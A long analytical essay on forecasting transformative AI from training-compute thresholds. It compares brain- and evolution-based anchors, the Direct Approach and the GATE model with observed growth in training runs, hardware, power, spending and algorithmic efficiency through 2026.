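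The authors call the bound soft, and it could fail in several ways. The formula for the loss would have to hold for training runs more than 10^11 times larger than Chinchilla's. If compute is split optimally between network size and data, a run of 10^35 FLOP needs about 4 × 10^15 parameters and nearly 5 × 10^18 tokens of text. GPT-3 was trained on 3 × 10^11 tokens, and people have written far less than 5 × 10^18.

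The assumption about competence is also less likely to hold for research than for chess. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which don't affect whether an argument works, so a single wrong step that ruins a proof can add almost nothing to the loss. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal one uses only 2 percent of the available evidence. If the unused evidence includes the wrong step, the model passes without being competent. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for judges with special tools or unlimited time, but a better judge has a lower s, which raises the compute required. In the example above, an ideal judge would raise it from 10^35 to about 10^46 FLOP.

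### From a brain figure to a share of jobs

Economists who model automation need more than one threshold, because AI systems can take over some tasks long before others. The economic model *GATE* uses separate figures for training a system and running it.

In the model, the compute needed to run a system for a year's work ranges from 10^15 FLOP for the easiest tasks to 10^24 FLOP for the hardest. The easiest tasks are close to reading printed characters, which early networks did with about a million operations per character. The figure for the hardest is an adjusted version of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The authors estimate that at the start of 2025 the world had about 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI systems. If somebody had already trained a system that could do the hardest tasks, all of that compute would have supported only 10,000 digital workers on them, compared with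 3.6 billion human workers.

For training, the model takes 10^36.5 FLOP as the amount that would automate every task, a rough central figure from Cotra, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. It assumes that AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and that this share begins to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP. From there it rises in a straight line for each order of magnitude of compute:

share of tasks = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − 30.6) / 5.9

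Each tenfold increase in C thus automates about another 15 percent of tasks. Developers can also compensate for too little training by using more compute when they run the system. By default, 100 times as much compute per task replaces a tenfold increase in training, and this can cover a training shortfall of up to a factor of about 300.

The model measures C in effective FLOP, which are physical FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since the start of 2025. Cotra's figure assumes 2020 algorithms, and the paper describes no adjustment for the five years in between. By the paper's rule of thumb, better algorithms halve the compute required about once a year, so the threshold should be roughly 30 times lower. This correction is small compared with a range of eight orders of magnitude.

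*GATE* is therefore not independent evidence for a threshold of this size. It models what would happen to the economy if Cotra's figure were right and automation spread smoothly as compute grew. A reader who saw similar numbers in both works could easily assume that they were reached separately, when *GATE* borrowed from Cotra. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation of influential models among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

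### Independence or a known algorithm

To compare all these thresholds, we can ask which algorithm each is supposed to be enough for, and whether someone could have worked it out without knowing how much current AI gains from compute, as Garfinkel's condition requires.

| Threshold | FLOP | Independent of current returns? | Enough for which algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before Cotra's adjustments | 10^24 | Yes | The brain's, which nobody knows |
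| Evolution | 10^41 | Yes, apart from a small correction for low values | A rerun of natural selection |
| Neural networks, short to long horizon | 10^31 to 10^38 | Partly | Networks of 2020, scaled to the size of a brain |
| Direct Approach, worked example | 10^35 | No | A language model trained to imitate human text |
| *GATE* | 10^36.5 | As far as Cotra's figures are | None in particular |

The neural-network anchors are only partly independent because the number of examples comes from machine learning. Cotra's correction for low values also depends on machine learning, since it uses what AI systems had failed to do by 2020. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that she derived her allowance for the inefficiency of machines largely from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which had little to do with machine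 learning in 2020. These comparisons make the estimate more independent, but they also give less reason to think it describes that year's algorithms.

Forecasters can't easily avoid this trade-off. To predict what an algorithm will do with 10^35 FLOP, they have to look at what it has done with less, which means relying on the rate of return that Garfinkel wanted to exclude. They can avoid this evidence by estimating the threshold from biology, but that estimate gives no reason to think that anything people know how to build would work at the threshold.

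However, breaking the condition weakens the Direct Approach less than it weakens a forecast based on impressions of progress. Hoffmann and colleagues knew how much compute their own experiments used, so a surprise about other laboratories' budgets doesn't change their formula. If companies increase compute faster than expected, they reach 10^35 FLOP earlier, just as they would reach a threshold taken from the brain earlier. Even a precise count of past FLOP would leave it uncertain whether the formula holds that far and whether a model that passed the judge's test could do the work.

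## Step two: when the threshold is reached and whether growth lasts

A threshold in FLOP becomes a date once a forecaster has predicted how large training runs will be in each coming year. The forecaster can work out the size of a run from money or from hardware:

FLOP in a run = spending × FLOP per dollar

FLOP in a run = chips available × share used × FLOP/s per chip × seconds

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained the model on 100,000 graphics chips for 90 to 120 days, at an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. That is 216 to 288 million chip-hours, costing between $540 million and $1 billion. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts the training compute at nearly 10^27 FLOP. If both estimates are right,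 each chip averaged about 10^15 FLOP/s, a little under half its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a run of this kind.

Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, finds that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch measures directly. Counted in orders of magnitude, about three quarters of the growth comes from bigger budgets. Whether it can last therefore depends mainly on how much developers can spend and whether there will be enough chips and power to buy.

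### Carey's forecast

Carey made this calculation in July 2018. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost DeepMind about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. If computing prices fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the range he used, OpenAI's trend implied that the cost of the largest training run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

He set two limits on spending. He assumed a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, around the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government, he set the limit at $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project had used. At his growth rate, a run would cost $20 billion after about 3.5 to 4.5 years and $200 billion after 5 to 6. New hardware that made compute another 1,000 times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years, so he concluded that the trend could last at most ten years.

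Carey calculated that the private limit would allow a run of about 1.3 × 10^7 petaflop/s-days, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This was about twice his median estimate of the compute in a childhood, 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. He expected a run to pass that median within 3.5 years, so step (b) seemed to hold narrowly for that threshold.

It was closer than he thought, because his formula mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude per year, when it is the number of years per order of magnitude. A budget of $20 billion is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and if prices fell tenfold every 12 years, a dollar would buy about twice as much compute by the time anyone spent that much. That budget would therefore buy about 4,000 times AlphaGo Zero's compute, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is barely above the threshold. With the faster fall in prices, the limit would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The error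 also makes his dates for reaching both spending limits three to six months too late.

### The trend after 2018

OpenAI thought the trend might last "several more years", but it ended almost immediately. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would have grown more than 500-fold over that period.

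Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, explained the error using 123 systems, where OpenAI had used 15. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also identified a separate group of very large systems from late 2015 onward, starting with AlphaGo, which big companies trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than usual. Compute in this group doubled only every 9.9 months. OpenAI's line began among ordinary systems and ended among the very large ones, so it included the jump between them and was too steep. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the systems in the large group partly by intuition and that the group's slower growth could be noise.

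Later records fit the slower rate well. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the computing power used in the largest known training run grew about 6,000-fold, doubling every eight and a half months. Epoch AI's faster figure, a doubling every 5.2 months, covers the five largest language models at each point since 2020. Language models started that period using far less computing power than companies could afford, so part of their growth was catching up.

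### When runs passed the brain-based thresholds

The table compares the first known run past each lifetime estimate with the date that Carey's trend implies, counting from July 2018.

| Threshold (FLOP) | What it represents | Date on Carey's trend | First known run past it | Where the total comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 × 10^22 | 18 years at Moravec's rate | Already passed | AlphaGo Master or AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Outside estimate from published details |
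| 5.7 × 10^23 | 18 years at Carlsmith's central rate | Early 2019 | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | Calculation from disclosed model size and data |
| 9 × 10^24 | 285 years at Carlsmith's central rate | Spring 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside estimate from hardware and duration |
| 5.7 × 10^26 | 18 years at Carey's median rate | End of 2021 | Grok 4, July 2025, or GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Outside estimates |
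| 9 × 10^27 | 285 years at Carey's median rate | Early 2023 | None known | – |

Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It is harder to date when a model first crossed 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26, close enough that a small error in the estimate could mean it crossed the threshold. Astra is probably past it, and a company may have crossed it earlier without announcing it.

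Carey's trend therefore reached the second threshold nearly three years too early and the fourth about four years too early. The delay made the run much cheaper. On his assumptions, 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost between $5 billion and $18 billion at the end of 2021, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Part of the gap arises because Carey's starting figure included preliminary experiments and Epoch AI's estimate covers only training, but most of it comes from waiting for better chips.

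Developers now rarely disclose how much compute they use to train a model. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it listed only Inflection-2's total as reported directly by the developer. For some others, it could estimate the total by multiplying parameters by training data, or chips by training time. Where a company had published too little even for that, Epoch AI estimated how much compute other models had needed to get the same scores on standard tests. When it tried this score-based method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

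An error of that size shifts the date a threshold is reached by only about six months at fivefold growth. It is a bigger problem for step (c), because a compute total inferred from a model's abilities can't serve as evidence about what compute achieves. The estimates for GPT-4 and the Grok models don't have this problem, since Epoch AI derived them from hardware and training time.

Growth rates over short periods are much less certain than single totals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal, and cites Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth between 2022 and 2024, which is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The interval for growth since 2020 is much narrower, at fourfold to sixfold a year.

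The record has also grown slowly recently. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Astra used about twice that 19 months later. With fivefold annual growth, it would have used about 13 times as much. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at the equivalent of 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Astra took about as many hours on newer chips. So most of the increase from Grok 4 to Astra seems to have come from faster chips rather than more of them. A similar lull after AlphaGo Zero ended when other companies caught up, so this one doesn't prove that growth has ended.

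### What could stop the growth

A longer run is the easiest way to get more computation from the same chips, but this method is nearly exhausted. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and have contributed about a third of all scaling since 2018. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can still finish with a better model. The typical frontier run would reach nine months around 2027. Astra took three or four months, so OpenAI could gain a factor of two or three this way, but only once.

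Chips are a tighter limit over several years. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training runs and well below the sixfold growth of 2023. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), supply could rise so quickly at first because factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could make a one-time switch to AI.

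A leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fivefold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year and reach about half after two years. Growth in its training runs would then have to slow to roughly the rate of chip supply, unless it devoted more of its chips to a single run.

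Electricity limits how fast companies can start using the chips. Astra's 100,000 chips needed roughly 0.3 gigawatts, based on Infobae's assumptions about racks and cooling. Nvidia's chief executive has said a successor with 400,000 chips is coming, which would need about 1.2 gigawatts, slightly more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Developers can build a site of that size in about two years, so power is unlikely to stop the next run or two. But researchers cited by Internazionale expect that by 2030 the largest training runs will need as much energy as New York uses today. The same article gives a forecast that all US data centres will use 12 percent of the country's electricity that year, while Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* projects as much as 17 percent.

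Money has limited growth less than Carey expected. He used the Apollo program as one benchmark for what a government can afford, and Construction Physics cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that AI capital spending in 2026 alone will take a larger share of GDP than Apollo did in total. Companies are paying for most of this out of revenue and borrowing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest cloud companies are on course to spend more on construction than they take in by the end of 2026. Yet it concludes, from a study of the AI company Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on further growth. That conclusion depends on revenue rising quickly, so a bad year for AI products could overturn it.

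A shortage of data wouldn't stop a company from using more compute, but could make the extra compute less useful. Under the formula behind the Direct Approach, each tenfold increase in compute requires about 3.5 times as much text. The ideal training run of 10^27 FLOP would use nearly 2 × 10^14 tokens, and one of 10^30 FLOP would use about 8 × 10^15. The public web probably has a few times 10^14 tokens of usable text, so a model that learns only by imitating human writing would run short of new text at around 10^28 FLOP. Developers can repeat the text, have models write more, or train on problems whose answers a computer can check, but the formula doesn't predict how well any of these will work.

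### The thresholds that remain

The next lifetime estimate, 9 × 10^27 FLOP, is well below all these ceilings. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. That is 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month, so the site could reach the threshold in about two months if its chips were as efficient training one model together as training many separately.

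For thresholds further out, cost is the clearest comparison. The next table shows what a run at each threshold would cost, starting from Astra and assuming that compute keeps growing fivefold a year and cost 3.5-fold.

| Threshold | FLOP | Date | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood at Carey's median rate, slow learning | 9 × 10^27 | Early 2028 | $3–6 billion |
| Cotra, neural network with short horizon | 10^31 | Mid-2032 | $0.6–1.3 trillion |
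| Cotra, neural network with medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2037 | $300–700 trillion |
| Direct Approach, worked example | 10^35 | 2038 | About $1,000 trillion |
| Cotra, evolution | 10^41 | 2046 | More than $10^19 |

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so nobody could pay for the runs in the last three rows, and growth has to slow long before those dates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that training runs could become about 3,000 times larger by 2030 if the trend continued, which would bring them to around 10^30 FLOP. By the table's arithmetic, a run that size would cost between $110 billion and $220 billion, about what Carey thought the US government could afford.

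If budgets stopped growing there, compute would increase only as chips improved. At 49 percent a year, each further tenfold increase would take almost six years. Runs would then reach 10^31 FLOP in the mid-2030s, the Direct Approach figure around 2060 and the evolution figure in the 2090s, assuming chips could keep improving for that long. Economic growth could allow larger budgets, which would bring these dates forward somewhat.

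Some published scenarios project more compute. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* fits a line through twelve frontier models from 2012 to 2026, estimates that compute grew 3.5-fold a year, and projects runs of about 10^31.4 FLOP in 2035 if this rate holds. A faster scenario reaches 10^32.1. Only the third scenario, in which compute grows tenfold a year, exceeds the Direct Approach figure, reaching 10^35.5. Compute grew about that fast on OpenAI's graph, but the earliest runs on it used no more than two graphics cards for a week.

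Step (b) is strong for low thresholds, since runs had passed Carlsmith's central figure by 2021 and the lowest one before Garfinkel wrote his essay. It has also held for middle thresholds up to about 10^27 FLOP, although growth took roughly twice as long as the 2018 trend implied. Prices fell in the extra time, so the runs cost a fraction of what Carey had allowed. Cotra's short-horizon threshold is borderline, because reaching it depends on whether someone would spend a trillion dollars on one model. For thresholds near 10^35 FLOP or above, growth in physical compute is not enough, so step (b) fails unless better algorithms lower the threshold enough.

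### One run or a whole laboratory?

All these dates refer to the compute used in the final training of a single model. OpenAI chose that measure in 2018 because it seemed the most closely related to how capable the best models are, but the connection has since weakened. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. But the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, an increase that final training compute alone doesn't show.

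Final training runs compete for chips with research experiments and with customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and inference, and that in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up half its chips for three months on one run. This competition limits the "share used" in the hardware formula, which helps explain why the largest run has hardly grown since early 2025 even though the companies' total capacity has grown rapidly, with OpenAI's rising about 17-fold in two years.

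Whether spending has reached Carey's $20 billion limit also depends on the unit chosen. A single run still costs 20 to 40 times less. But Carey based his limit on entire research budgets, and by that measure OpenAI and Anthropic have both already passed it. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

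Thresholds also move closer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If each did as much work as Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply, together they could perform 3 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Half of that, the share for research and development, is about 15 times Astra's total. It is also more than 9 × 10^27 FLOP, a level no single training run is known to have reached. The real figure is probably lower, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than large training runs.

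The right total depends on what the threshold represents. A lifetime estimate covers one learner's education, so the closest match is all the computing that shaped the finished model. That includes reinforcement learning, which companies now add after the model has learned to predict text. In this stage, the model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Discarded experiments are part of the search for a learning algorithm, which lifetime estimates leave out, so counting them would make the threshold look closer than it is.

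Inference, which means running a trained system, should instead be compared with estimates of the brain's computing rate. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fleet ran at about 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is the rate of a million brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, or a thousand on Carey's median. A company can use much of such a fleet on one hard problem for a few days, and this wouldn't appear in the record of training runs.

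## How better algorithms lower the compute required

The threshold of 10^35 FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2022. No company or government could pay for a run that large at anything like today's prices, but researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. In the model above, R falls while C rises, so the two can meet far below 10^35 FLOP. When they meet depends on how fast R falls, which is much harder to measure than the size of a training run.

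### Fixing the result and tracking the compute

Researchers usually measure this by picking a level of performance and tracking how much training compute is needed to reach it as methods improve. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt six leading classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's 2012 accuracy, and counted the operations. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over those seven years.

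Forecasters multiply physical FLOP by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to get effective FLOP, the unit that *GATE* uses. For example, a run of 10^27 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2022 is 10^28 effective FLOP in 2022 terms. This total can be compared only with a threshold based on 2022 algorithms, not with a lifetime estimate, which is already based on the brain's own algorithm.

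Language models are harder to measure, because companies hide their training compute and new models soon get nearly full marks on any test. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past systems. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Ho later reviewed this and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The central estimates for training on text range from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and their combined error ranges run from almost no progress to 300-fold. Ho's own best guess, which includes the reinforcement learning that now follows training on text, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

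Both common ways of estimating this progress have serious weaknesses. One is to find models with similar scores and fit a line to the decline in the compute they used. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, so a line through those two points gives an implausible efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year. The other is Ho's statistical approach, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could distort the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

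One comparison provides some evidence that algorithms have improved quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that this required algorithmic efficiency to increase two to five times a year.

### Where the gains come from

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho's two possible explanations are that much of the progress came from better training data and that some inventions save more compute the larger the model is.

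In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation by training small modern Transformers, Transformers without the refinements made since 2017, and LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, while a Transformer can draw on any part of the text directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The refinements since 2017 had little effect on how Transformers improved with scale.

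They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with the Transformers of 2020 cuts the compute required by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla correction of 2022, for networks that were too large and trained on too little text, cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of only 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

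The extrapolation is long, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the target, and few people have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM. But if the pattern holds, part of what looks like steady invention comes from growing budgets. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and changed nothing afterwards would still have pulled further ahead of LSTMs every year as its models grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers built as a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models rises 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is always about double that of ordinary Transformers, so by that measure the rate of progress is zero.

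Cotra based her compute threshold on the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't lower it any further. A rate of algorithmic progress measured from 2012 includes that switch, so a forecaster who uses it to lower a 2020 threshold in later years is assuming another equally valuable improvement.

Better data can lower her threshold. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, curators filtered far more of the web with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. In training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by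 a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44, but changing both at once produced a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, measuring a combined gain of 7.9 where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Multiplying the savings from separate inventions therefore exaggerates progress.

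Patel and Han think the newer recipes saved compute and also made large runs possible, by preventing the failures that ruin training when networks grow and the work is spread over many more chips. A test on small models would miss most of that second benefit.

A rough estimate from training costs also gives a modest rate of improvement. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a program that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed. Together they account for a 40-fold reduction over the seven years, or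 about 1.7-fold a year.

The compute required falls by a factor of around 1.6 to 2.1 a year in experiments on small models and in reconstructions based on them, and by a factor of 3 to 20 in comparisons of real, mostly much larger models. Gains that grow with scale would explain part of the difference. Another part comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute, but that figure excludes the compute spent on the original. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to repeat what a larger model can already do, but it can't do this for the first AGI, which will have no larger model to copy.

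### How Cotra's date came out too late

Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. She chose a slower rate than theirs, reasoning that researchers had been able to work directly on a well-defined image test, whereas nobody can yet test methods on a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She estimated that the compute required would halve every two to three years, a rate of roughly 30 percent a year.

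In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms improved threefold instead of the expected 30 percent. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. With Epoch AI's numbers in Davidson's model, Crox got a date of 2030.

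The reassessment puts GPT-3 about twelve orders of magnitude short of AGI. Closing that gap takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from about 2042 to 2032. Faster growth also makes errors in the threshold less important, since a tenfold error shifts the date by less than a year instead of almost two. However, physical compute would have to supply six and a half of the twelve orders. That means runs of about 10^30 FLOP, which would cost more than $100 billion each on the estimates in the last section. If budgets stopped growing before reaching that level, the date would be later, so faster growth alone probably can't bring it forward to 2030. Reaching AGI by then would take a lower threshold or substantial help from AI researchers.

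Scott Alexander, who wrote the reassessment, blames the error on the choice of task. By 2019 AlexNet's level of performance was easy to reach and most of the simple improvements had been made, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve. This fits the low rates for GPT-2-level models. But the threefold figure comes from the 2024 study, so it has all the problems described above, including a baseline that predates the Transformer. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had criticised Cotra in 2022 for using a single value for algorithmic progress instead of a range. The same criticism applies to a corrected forecast that uses exactly 3.0.

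The Direct Approach's threshold of 10^35 FLOP shows how much depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table assumes that physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra and that costs rise 3.5-fold a year. It counts algorithmic gains from 2022 because the formula behind the threshold dates from that year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Basis | Threshold reached | Physical FLOP in the run | Cost of the run |
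|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's assumption | Late 2035 | 3 × 10^33 | $55–100 trillion |
| 1.57 times | Small models, 2019–2025 | 2034 | 4 × 10^32 | $11–21 trillion |
| 2.1 times | Reconstruction of 2012–2023 | Early 2033 | 3 × 10^31 | $1.7–3.1 trillion |
| 3 times | Statistical estimate for 2012–2023 | 2031 | 3 × 10^30 | $280–510 billion |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess, all training | Late 2028 | 3 × 10^28 | $7–13 billion |

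The dates are only seven years apart, but the costs differ by a factor of nearly 8,000. At Cotra's rate, the run would cost most of the world's annual output, so step (b) would fail. At Ho's rate, several companies could afford it before the end of the decade.

The last row is the least suitable for this threshold, though, because the threshold is for imitating human writing. Ho's figure includes reinforcement learning and data chosen to improve performance on tests, neither of which necessarily helps a model imitate. A gain of two or three times a year is a safer assumption. Step (b) then depends on whether somebody will spend between a few hundred billion and a few trillion dollars on one model.

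### Yudkowsky's checks against the past

Yudkowsky objected to the idea of a smooth rate, whatever its value. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he argued that the makers of AGI won't follow Cotra's route a bit more efficiently each year. They will use a different method that consumes computing power in a different way. If progress really amounted to a halving every two to three years, he said, it should also be possible to match later achievements with old methods and a little more compute. He gave two examples:

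- matching GPT-2 with a pre-Transformer network and no other technique invented after 2017, using about twice GPT-2's compute;
- playing Go at a professional level with the techniques of 2006, using 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo.

He plainly expected both to fail, but he didn't test either.

Later research supports him on GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 compute levels, LSTMs need about 77 times as much compute as modern Transformers to perform equally well. Part of that gap comes from refinements that GPT-2 lacked, but two earlier estimates of the gain from switching to Transformers alone are 60 times and 20 to 50 times. The gap also grows with model size, and GPT-2 was larger than the models of 2017. The Transformer therefore saved about as much compute as Cotra's rate of progress would have saved in ten to fifteen years. But if the curves hold, a developer with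 a large enough budget could have matched GPT-2 with an LSTM.

The evidence for Go is indirect. AlphaGo relied on deep neural networks, which researchers could hardly train in 2006. Making a network wider didn't help much, and making it deeper didn't work at all. Nobody had a standard way to turn more compute into one better model, so the leading 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. A Go program from 2006 would have had to do without deep networks, however much compute it had.

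A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used experiments with old and new chess engines to estimate what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer championship. Modern algorithms would have reduced the winner's compute about 50-fold, while modern hardware would have reduced the cost of that compute far more than 1,000-fold. For play at the 2015 level, algorithms mattered more than hardware, because the older algorithms basically can't be scaled up that far. If Go is similar, 16 times AlphaGo's compute would have been far too little with 2006 algorithms, and perhaps no affordable amount would have been enough.

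A multiplier compares the compute two methods need for the same result, so it can't describe a case where the old method levels off below that result. Researchers get finite numbers because they usually choose a level that the old method did reach, like AlexNet's accuracy or the play of the 1995 champion. Cotra distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, and used the image study only for the first. Davidson's model also leaves out breakthroughs. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, it assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up methods of the current kind.

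That assumption has held up fairly well so far. Yudkowsky's own example of a technique that might upset Cotra's calculation was mixture of experts, although he doubted it would succeed. It is now widely used and roughly halves the compute required, which fits a smooth trend. The largest break from the trend since 2020 came in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and a colleague estimated that the early ones improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. Byrnes lists reasoning, training on human feedback and the use of tools among the changes that can't be measured as gains in efficiency. The two views are compatible, because a compute multiplier is meaningful for a test that older models could partly pass but not for a long project that none of them could finish.

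It is therefore reasonable to assume a smooth rate of algorithmic progress if present methods would reach AGI with some finite amount of compute, since a new method could then only bring the date forward. If present methods level off before reaching AGI, the rate can't be used to predict how long researchers will need to find a better one.

### When AI systems do the research

Available compute already affects knowledge of algorithms, although the model above treats them as separate inputs. Researchers need large experiments to discover which ideas work at scale. Some ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. Others, such as reasoning, would probably not have helped a model the size of GPT-2. The connection becomes much closer when AI systems do some of the research, because a company can then increase its research effort directly by using more chips.

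Even if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the effect on the date could be limited. In the slow case of the earlier example, required compute (R) is six orders of magnitude above available compute (C) when C passes B. C then rises by half an order of magnitude a year and R falls by a quarter of an order, so the gap closes in eight years. If AI doubled the rate at which R fell from that point on, the gap would close in six years. The doubling would matter more if budgets stopped growing when C passed B, because it would cut the wait from 24 years to 12.

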